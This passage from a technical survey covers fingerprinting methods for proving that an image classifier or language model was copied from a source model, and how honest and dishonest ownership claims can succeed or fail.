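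Lukas and colleagues found that training a surrogate from scratch defeats IPGuard. These surrogates gave the recorded label for 17.6% of IPGuard's points, and reference models did so for 16.3%, so a match is almost no evidence that a suspect model was derived from the source model.

The source's labels only roughly determine where a copy's boundary runs between the training images, so a point just past the source's boundary may not be past the copy's. A larger k could move the point past both, but the owner can't tell from the source model alone how far to move it. The search for conferrable examples gets this information from the surrogates.

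### Characteristic Examples

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *High-Robustness, Low-Transferability Fingerprinting of Neural Networks*, tried to make fingerprints both durable and specific without training other models. They adjust random pixels until the source model assigns a chosen label, such as "strawberry", with near certainty, and call the resulting images Characteristic Examples. These are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, because there is no original photograph and hence no correct label for the source model to get wrong.

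To make the label survive pruning, the researchers add small random changes to the source's weights during the search. The image must then work for many slightly different versions of the source. They also average the gradient over ten such versions at each step.

To reduce transfer to unrelated networks, a filter removes the broad, smooth patterns from the image after each step and keeps the fine detail. Networks rely heavily on the smooth patterns, which other research had linked to the transfer of adversarial examples. On ImageNet-sized images, the filter removes only about 0.4% of the frequency components.

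Wang and colleagues tested 100 images made using VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier. They counted how often pruned copies of VGG-16 gave the chosen label, and how often VGG-19, a separate network of similar design, gave it. The table shows results for filtered images.

| Largest random change to each weight | VGG-16 with 40% of weights pruned | VGG-16 with 80% of weights pruned | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
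| None | 69% | 29% | 16% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 56% | 24% |
| 0.003 | 100% | 98% | 75% |
| 0.007 | 100% | 100% | 98% |

The filter clearly helps. VGG-19 gave the chosen label to 47% of images made without the filter or any weight changes, compared with 16% of filtered images. But changing the weights leads to the same conflict seen with IPGuard. Small changes make the label more durable with little downside, while large ones produce images that almost any similar network would label the same way.

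The researchers judge each method by its uniqueness score, which is the pruned copy's rate minus VGG-19's rate. The best score here was 65 percentage points, for copies with 40% to 60% of their weights pruned.

All the copies in this test kept most of the source's behaviour, and there was only one unrelated network. Random changes to the weights approximate pruning reasonably well, but not theft by training a different network on the source's labels.

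### Calculating how far past the boundary to go

Yang and colleagues calculate a suitable distance for each image with a method called AnaFP. They start from a training photograph that the source labels correctly by a wide margin and find the shortest step that changes its label. They then lengthen the step by a factor τ, which must satisfy

1 + 2e / (g · d) < τ < m / (2 · L · d)

The quantities are:

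- d: the length of the shortest step that changes the source's label
- e: the most that a thief's modifications shift any score at the new point
- g: how fast the new label's lead grows in the source as the image moves past the boundary
- m: the smallest lead that independent models give the correct label on the original photograph
- L: the fastest rate at which independent models' scores change with distance

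The lower limit protects against changes to a stolen model. At τ times the shortest step, the point lies (τ − 1)d past the boundary, where the "dog" score exceeds the "cat" score by about g(τ − 1)d. A thief's modifications could lower the "dog" score by e and raise the "cat" score by e, so this difference must be greater than 2e.

The upper limit protects honest competitors. Their models start with a lead of at least m for "cat", and this lead can shrink by at most 2L per unit of distance. After a step of total length τd, the models still output "cat" as long as 2Lτd is less than m.

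Suppose the shortest step is 0.2 long, with g = 20, e = 0.5, m = 6 and L = 10. The lower limit is 1 + 1/4 = 1.25 and the upper limit is 6/4 = 1.5, so the point must be between 0.25 and 0.30 from the photograph. If modifications could shift scores by 1.2 instead of 0.5, the lower limit would rise to 1.6, no distance would satisfy both limits, and the owner would discard the photograph. The permitted range is an estimate of the conferrable interval along one direction.

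The formula gives a guarantee only if e, m and L cover every possible copy and competitor. Yang and colleagues estimate them from small groups of models, and the strictest estimates left no usable points. Their main results use the median values of m and L, which gave 56 points. About half of the independent models used for the estimates have a smaller lead than the median, so the formula no longer guarantees that even those models will answer "cat". Relaxing the values much further gave 1,158 points but worse separation.

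The calculation still appears useful for choosing a distance. AnaFP had an AUC of 0.957 on CIFAR-10, where 1.0 would mean that every copy ranked above every independent model. Choosing a distance between the lower and upper limits for each image worked best. Using the same probability gap for every image did worse, and placing every point at its lower limit or every point at its upper limit did worse still.

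### Meeting points of boundaries and learned inputs

Geng and colleagues place IrisFP's points near where the boundaries between all the labels meet. With C labels, they search for points where the target label has a probability of 1/C + b and the other labels share the rest equally. For ten labels and b = 0.2, the target gets 30% and each other label about 7.8%.

A point near the boundary between only two labels might have probabilities of 53% and 47%, a lead of 6 percentage points. The IrisFP point leads by about 22 percentage points without being deep inside the target's region. Geng and colleagues assume that a larger lead keeps the label the same under small shifts, and that independent models will give different labels because their boundaries meet elsewhere. However, a lead in probability doesn't measure distance in the input space, and a shift could let any of the nine other labels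 overtake the target.

*LiteGuard* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) trains each input together with a small verifier instead of specifying the input's distance from the boundary. The verifier multiplies the model's outputs by learned weights and turns their sum into a score between 0 and 1. Training pushes the score towards 1 for the source model and towards 0 for independent models. The method can therefore use differences between probabilities even if the predicted label stays the same, and it works for models that output numbers instead of labels.

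LiteGuard needs few fully trained models. In the main test, the researchers used two, the source and one independent model, along with versions of both saved partway through training. They assume that these saved versions vary enough for the verifiers to work on new copies and independent models.

The table gives AUCs for new models in image classification. The three experiments used different sets of copies, and AnaFP's results are for a different dataset, so small differences between the methods mean little.

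| Method and dataset | All copies | Fine-tuned copies | Distilled copies | Adversarially trained copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnaFP, CIFAR-10 | 0.957 | 0.979 | 0.756 | 0.983 |
| IrisFP, CIFAR-100 | 0.916 | 0.953 | 0.927 | 0.758 |
| LiteGuard, CIFAR-100 | 0.936 | 0.996 | 0.786 | 0.980 |

Distilled copies were the hardest to recognise for AnaFP and LiteGuard. This fits the explanation for IPGuard's failure, since distillation builds a new boundary instead of slightly shifting the old one. IrisFP did much better on distilled copies in this test, perhaps because the owner selects its fingerprints partly by how distilled copies respond. But it performed poorly on adversarially trained copies, and on Tiny-ImageNet its AUC for them was 0.545, barely better than guessing.

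The same four researchers wrote all three papers, and none of the papers compares its method with conferrable examples. Their results for older methods can also differ greatly from those first reported. IPGuard separated every fine-tuned copy from every independent model in its original experiments, but had an AUC of only 0.741 for fine-tuned copies in the AnaFP comparison. Stronger fine-tuning or a less favourable k could explain the difference.

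### Photographs that the source already gets wrong

An owner can also skip the search and use the source model's ordinary mistakes. In *Queries, Representation & Detection*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) call this the Anna Karenina Heuristic, after the opening line of Tolstoy's novel: happy families are all alike, but each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. Similarly, models that classify an input correctly all give the same answer, but they can misclassify it in different ways.

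The owner selects labelled photographs that the source model misclassifies and checks whether a suspect model gives them the same wrong labels. These photographs are not adversarial examples because nobody has altered them, but the test relies on the same evidence as a conferrable example: a particular error that copies repeat but independent models do not.

Godinot and colleagues prove a lower limit on how often another model departs from the source's mistakes. Let a be the source's accuracy, b the suspect's accuracy and D the share of all photographs on which their labels differ. Then

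share of the source's mistakes that the suspect labels differently ≥ (D − (1 − b)) / (1 − a)

When the source is right and the two labels differ, the suspect must be wrong. This happens on at most 1 − b of all photographs, so the rest of the disagreement must occur on photographs the source gets wrong. Dividing that remainder by 1 − a, the share of photographs the source gets wrong, gives the result.

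Suppose both models are 90% accurate and disagree on 15% of photographs. The suspect then labels at least (0.15 − 0.10) / 0.10 = 50% of the source's mistakes differently, compared with 15% of randomly chosen photographs. If the two models disagree on 10% of photographs or fewer, the formula gives no useful lower bound, because they could share most or all of their mistakes.

An exact copy repeats every mistake, so the test always detects it. The proof doesn't cover copies that a thief has modified, so Godinot and colleagues tested the method on two existing collections of stolen and unrelated models. They set each threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of unrelated models. The table gives the share of stolen models caught with 100 queries.

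| How the thief made the copy | Random photographs | IPGuard | Ordinary mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Transfer learning | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| Pruning | 71% | 94% | 91% |
| Training on the source's probabilities | 46% | 64% | 78% |
| Training on the source's labels | 7% | 12% | 46% |
| Training on labels, with adversarial training | 6% | 2% | 92% |

Fine-tuned copies in these collections were so similar to the source that random photographs were enough to identify all of them. A fingerprint's success on such copies is therefore poor evidence that a complicated search was necessary.

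The last three rows are more informative because in those cases the thief trained a new model on the source's answers. Testing with ordinary mistakes worked better than IPGuard in all three, but still missed more than half of the copies trained on labels alone. The sample correlation method of Guan and colleagues did best on those copies, catching 59%. It also uses photographs that the source gets wrong, but compares the model's outputs for pairs of images.

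The difference in the last row is probably large because adversarial training removes errors that depend on a slight alteration. The copy can still learn the source's mistakes on unaltered photographs from the source's labels.

Training on true labels may remove this advantage. In the AnaFP comparison, ordinary mistakes identified adversarially trained copies with an AUC of only 0.627. The thief made those copies by training the source model further on a mix of clean data and adversarial examples. If that training used true labels, it would have corrected some of the mistakes the owner was looking for.

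### Whether adversarial search is still worthwhile

Godinot and colleagues found that their simple baseline performed about as well overall as the best existing methods, which is strong evidence that a complex fingerprint is not necessarily better. But they did not re-implement conferrable examples, so their result does not establish that a search using surrogates and reference models is unnecessary.

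The test collections also affect the comparison. Godinot and colleagues measured how often two models disagree on the source's mistakes. This measure separated stolen from unrelated pairs fairly well in the collection that Guan and colleagues had built to test their own method, but the two groups overlapped much more in a collection of classifiers for flower species and dog breeds. An owner who relies on ordinary mistakes could therefore get good results on one task and poor ones on another.

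In later tests, adversarial search did better than ordinary mistakes when the owner could use other models to guide it. On CIFAR-10, AnaFP had an AUC of 0.957, compared with 0.723 for ordinary mistakes. For distilled copies, the figures were 0.756 and 0.616. Geng and colleagues also report higher AUCs for IrisFP than for the baseline, but they describe the baseline as adversarial examples made from misclassified photographs. If that is what they tested, their figures do not measure ordinary mistakes alone.

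The two approaches can also be combined. Godinot and colleagues started IPGuard's search from photographs that the source misclassified, which raised the share of stolen models detected by 10 percentage points on one collection. An owner could try the same with conferrable examples, although the source is usually required to classify the original image correctly.

### When models stop making mistakes

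As models improve, ordinary mistakes become harder to use as signs of descent. Two models that never err give every input its correct label, so their labels can't show whether one came from the other. A model's labels can identify its origin only on inputs where at least one of the models is wrong or there is no correct answer.

High accuracy alone does not make the remaining mistakes less informative. Suppose two models improve from 90% to 99% accuracy and now disagree on 1.5% of photographs instead of 15%. The formula still guarantees that they differ on at least half of the source's mistakes, since (0.015 − 0.01) / 0.01 is also 50%. But mistakes are rarer, so the owner needs more labelled photographs to find them. Finding 100 takes about 1,000 photographs at 90% accuracy, 10,000 at 99% and 100,000 at 99.9%.

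Wrong labels in the dataset then become a greater problem. Suppose 50 of 10,000 photographs have the wrong label and the source makes 50 real mistakes on the rest. If it classifies the 50 mislabelled photographs correctly, half of its 100 apparent mistakes are correct answers. Any good competitor would also give those answers and seem more closely related to the source than it is.

Many models may also share the mistakes that remain, for example because the photographs are ambiguous. Lei and colleagues found that models disagreed less when trained on more data, but this does not settle the question, because total disagreement must fall when models make fewer errors. Knowing whether mistakes are becoming weaker evidence of descent requires measuring the share of one model's errors that another repeats.

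The 2026 AnaFP experiments, which used 120 independent models for each task, provide indirect evidence. As a sign of descent, ordinary mistakes had an AUC of 0.851 on MNIST and 0.723 on CIFAR-10. Networks usually make far fewer errors on MNIST, so mistakes aren't necessarily useless when they are rare. But the tasks and architectures differed, and AUC doesn't measure how many errors the independent models shared. These results can't establish whether shared errors are becoming more common over time.

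An owner may run out of ordinary mistakes long before running out of adversarial examples. The accurate, conventionally trained network that Paiton and colleagues tested still misclassified nearly every photograph after a tiny step towards the nearest boundary. But the owner still has to test whether independent models make the same adversarial errors.

A classifier that labelled every recognisable image correctly would have no adversarial examples, and so no conferrable ones. It would still have to assign labels to images of random pixels, which have no correct label. Two such classifiers could label those images differently, so fingerprints like Characteristic Examples could in principle still distinguish them.

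## When a transferable example is presented as a conferrable one

Only testing an altered image on independent models can show whether it is conferrable or transferable. The image itself doesn't show this, and the source model and its copies can label an altered cat "dog" in either case.

An owner who shows that a suspect model answers "dog" has proved little until someone measures how often independent models do the same. That rate depends on which independent models are tested. Lukas and colleagues found that reference models trained on CINIC gave the target label significantly less often than those trained on CIFAR-10, the dataset used to train the source model. An owner who reported only the CINIC results would get a higher conferrability score for the same images. A dishonest owner could also raise the score by picking reference models that resist small alterations.

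In many fingerprinting papers, there is nobody to check this choice. Yang and colleagues consider only an owner and an attacker, and the owner runs the test, as in *LiteGuard*. This is enough for an owner who privately wants to know whether a rival copied their model, but it can't settle a legal dispute, because the owner gains from a positive result.

### What a judge checks

Liu, Zhang and colleagues describe a dispute between three parties. An accuser claims that a suspect's model derives from the accuser's own source model, and a judge decides. For a fingerprint made of conferrable examples, the judge accepts the claim if:

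1. The source model gives the recorded labels, and those labels are wrong.
2. The suspect's model gives the same wrong labels.
3. The fingerprint and source model match a cryptographic commitment, a sealed record that the accuser cannot change later.
4. The accuser's commitment has an earlier timestamp than the suspect's, if the suspect made one.

The first two conditions need to hold only for a share of the inputs above a set threshold.

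The timestamp prevents an accuser from waiting for a competitor to release a model and then making examples that fool it. But transferable examples can fool models that haven't been trained yet, so an accuser can register a set of them, wait for a competitor to release a model, and then claim that the model is a copy.

Transferable examples are also misclassified, so requiring a wrong label does not exclude them. The judge's list lacks the condition that almost no reference model gives the target label. A dishonest accuser only has to leave out the part of the search that steers reference models away from that label.

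Methods that compare outputs without requiring an error have the opposite weakness. *FIT-Print* describes false claims that use unusually easy images, which independent models all classify correctly with high confidence. In a test of one such method on dog-breed classifiers, these images reduced the average distance between independent models and the source from 0.131 to 0.093. The independent models therefore appeared closer to the source than real copies, whose average distance was 0.108.

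### Setting the threshold

The same threshold has to apply to every claim, so the judge must choose it before receiving any. To do this, the judge trains a source model, makes an honest fingerprint for it, and measures the agreement of copies and independent models. The threshold can then be the highest agreement among independent models, the lowest among copies, or the average across both groups.

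Liu, Zhang and colleagues did this for six ownership schemes, including the one based on conferrable examples. They made their copies by fine-tuning the source model on its own labels. Such copies stay very close to the source, so it is hard for a false claim to reach the threshold based on them.

They then took the role of a dishonest accuser, using 100 transferable images with each pixel value changed by up to 16 brightness steps. The table gives the results for the conferrable-example scheme.

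| Task | Threshold from independent models | Average threshold | Threshold from copies | Agreement of the innocent model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 28% | 57.5% | 87% | 94.3% to 99.0% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 14% | 30% | 46% | 72.6% to 93.7% |
| Faces, Amazon Rekognition | 21% | 28.5% | 36% | 68.4% |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, agreement was lowest when the accuser's and suspect's models had different architectures and no training images in common. It was higher when the models shared either an architecture or training images.

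In every test, the innocent model agreed with the accuser's model more often than the least similar real copy agreed with its source on an honest fingerprint, so a judge who raised the threshold enough to reject these false claims would also miss some real copies. The thresholds Lukas and colleagues chose for CIFAR-10 would not have stopped the false claims. They range from 63% at the smallest perturbation budget to 87% at the largest, and lie about midway between the average agreement of surrogates and that of reference models.

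Rekognition is a commercial service that analyses faces. The researchers knew neither its architecture nor its training data, and prepared their images using a model trained on celebrity photographs. The task has only two labels, male and female, so a model guessing at random would match about half of the wrong labels and exceed all three thresholds. But Rekognition was not guessing, since it rated the original faces in the five printed examples at least 99.8% likely to be female and the altered versions 88.3% to 99.9% likely to be male.

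The accuser does not need a highly accurate model. On CIFAR-10, a model with 75.0% accuracy was enough to pass the average threshold against a suspect model with 86.3% accuracy. But the accuser had data from the same distribution as the suspect's training data. Liu, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that false claims may fail against models trained on rare or private data.

A judge could make false claims harder by assigning the target labels. Two of the other schemes tested require particular wrong labels. The output of the CIFAR-10 model with a different architecture and different data matched those labels on 69.3% of the images, compared with 94.3% when any wrong label counted. The 69.3% figure is below the 87% threshold from copies but above the average threshold of 57.5%, although a scheme with assigned labels would need its own thresholds.

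Geng and colleagues give each fingerprint its own threshold and count a suspect model as a copy if it passes enough thresholds. A judge would still need trustworthy reference models to recalculate the thresholds, because the owner derives them from models the owner trained.

### Giving the judge more control

In the most direct safeguard that Liu, Zhang and colleagues propose, the judge trains independent models and tests the accuser's fingerprint on them. If the fingerprint identifies all of them as stolen, the judge rejects the fingerprint. This restores the missing condition by measuring transfer to reference models. The drawback is that the judge must train several models for each kind of task.

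A judge who rejects a fingerprint only if it flags every independent model is lenient, since one that flags nine out of ten would still pass. A stricter judge could reject it for flagging even one, but would then also reject some honest owners' claims. The judge's models also have to stay secret. An accuser who can submit many claims might use the decisions to reconstruct those models, then find images that fool other independent models but not the judge's. Liu, Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the number of claims or charging for them.

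Alternatively, the owner can register only the source model, and the judge can generate the fingerprint by searching for conferrable examples if a dispute arises. This prevents the accuser from substituting transferable images, but the judge has to train the surrogate and reference models, 36 in total in the original method. Separating conferrable from transferable examples then depends on how well the search works, and in the original experiments many of the examples it produced still fooled new reference models.

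An accuser could also prove cryptographically that they followed the prescribed search. The proof would have to cover the training of the source model, since the accuser could otherwise manipulate the model to produce the examples they want. Liu, Zhang and colleagues consider that proving the training would take far too much computation. Even a valid proof would not guarantee that new independent models avoid the error.

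Finally, competitors can protect themselves through adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the innocent model's agreement from 94.3% to 32.5%, below the average threshold but still above the 28% threshold from independent models. It also lowered accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%, and it takes 3 to 30 times as long as normal training. An accuser can respond with larger alterations, though a judge can notice these more easily. Adversarial training does not restore the distinction, because thieves can also use it to remove the shared errors from a copy.

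Testing independent models works only if the accuser made the fingerprint before seeing the suspect's model. Without timestamps, an accuser could search for images that fool only the accuser's and the suspect's models. The judge's reference models would classify these images correctly, so the images would appear conferrable and the innocent suspect would look like a surrogate. Liu, Zhang and colleagues knew of no existing model with such a timestamp.

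### Limiting what an accuser can register

*FIT-Print* requires the owner to register a signature in advance, such as a black-and-white logo of 256 pixels. The owner then alters a set of images until the source model's outputs on them reproduce the signature. In one version, each pixel depends on whether the model's outputs for an image before and after alteration are more similar than a set limit. A suspect model counts as a copy if it gets at most 31.6% of the pixels wrong, which allows 80 errors out of 256. If each pixel were an independent coin toss, the chance of passing would be about one in a billion.

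That figure is not a bound on false claims, because a dishonest accuser doesn't rely on chance. The researchers therefore tested an accuser who included independent models in the search. The resulting signatures still did not transfer to the innocent models. But the models used in that search were ImageNet classifiers and their derivatives, while the source models classified flowers or dog breeds. An accuser who trained several models for the suspect's own task, as in the experiments by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, might find signatures that do transfer.

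*FIT-Print* makes transferable evidence harder to produce, but the judge still has to assume that independent models won't reproduce the signature. The researchers say they have no formal proof of this. The scheme also needs a trusted registry, which does not yet exist.

*iSeal* (2025), a method for language models, requires the developer to embed a secret during training and lets the judge choose the test queries. Its main argument against ordinary fingerprints is that anyone with a model's weights can make one. A thief could use a stolen copy to find errors that the original shares. Those errors might show that the two models are related, but not which came first. An embedded secret ties the claim to the original developer, but embedding it changes the model and cannot protect one that is already finished. The method also replaces the evidence from naturally shared errors rather than making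 it more reliable.

*SELF* (2025) avoids chosen inputs by computing a language model's fingerprint from its weights. This may be worthwhile because, in the paper's experiments, a specially constructed input raised an older method's similarity score for two unrelated models, Llama2-7B and Qwen1.5-7B, from 28% to 95%. But the judge needs the suspect's weights, so an owner who can only query a rival's service cannot use the method.

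### Honest tests that accuse innocent models

An honest accuser can also make a false accusation. In the *FIT-Print* experiments, IPGuard wrongly identified a copy in 30.6% of 144 comparisons between unrelated models. MetaV, which extends the method of Lukas and colleagues with a trained verifier, did so in 4.8%, and *FIT-Print* did so in none. But in two-thirds of these comparisons, one model came from a flower classifier and the other from a dog classifier, so the rates may be higher for competing models that do the same task.

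The clearest evidence concerns dataset inference, a different kind of fingerprint. Dataset inference compares how far the owner's private training images and some public images lie from a suspect model's decision boundary. A model's training images tend to lie farther from its boundary than other images do, so if the private images lie farther away than the public ones, this suggests that the suspect model learned from the owner's data, either directly or through the source model.

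Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, proved that this test can accuse a model trained on entirely separate data from the same distribution. For a simplified linear model, the probability of a false accusation is

1 − Φ(√(kD) / (2√(2m)))

Here k is the number of private images in the test, m is the number of training images, D is the number of input dimensions that contain only noise, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With D = 10 and 50,000 training images, the probability is about 49% for ten test images and still 31% for 10,000. A larger D would reduce this probability, but under the paper's assumptions too much noise also makes the model inaccurate.

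Experiments with real networks show the same problem. *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (2022) reports that when CIFAR-10 was randomly split in half, dataset inference flagged a model trained on one half as stolen from the owner of the other half, with high confidence. In tests by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, an independent CIFAR-10 model scored 90.0% on a normalised measure of the difference, while the lowest-scoring real copy scored 72.8%. Any threshold low enough to catch that copy would also have flagged the independent model.

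Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Holmes*, found that fine-tuning from public models does not solve the problem. They fine-tuned two networks of different architectures on separate halves of CIFAR-10, and dataset inference identified each as stolen from the other, with p-values of around 10⁻²⁸ and 10⁻⁴⁸. Even p-values this small show only that the suspect model treats the private and public images differently, which an innocent model might also do.

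Zhu and colleagues did not test conferrable examples, so these results do not carry over to them directly. They tested two other fingerprints, including the universal alterations of Peng and colleagues, and neither falsely identified the independent models as copies. But on CIFAR-10, both detected only an exact copy of the source. There is still reason to expect false accusations with conferrable examples, because Lukas and colleagues observed that reference models trained on the same dataset as the source were more likely to share its adversarial errors. The competitor with the most similar data therefore runs the greatest risk.

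The remedy in *Holmes* is to compare the suspect with two additional models. The owner makes one by disrupting what the source model learned specifically from its training images. The owner makes the other, a benign model, by fine-tuning the same public model on only part of those images. A classifier then learns which differences in output are particular to the source model. The owner has to train both additional models and needs the suspect's probabilities as well as its labels. In the main tests, the method recognised every kind of copy and did not flag the independent model as a copy on either CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Without the benign model, it wrongly flagged the independent model on CIFAR-10, with a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁰.
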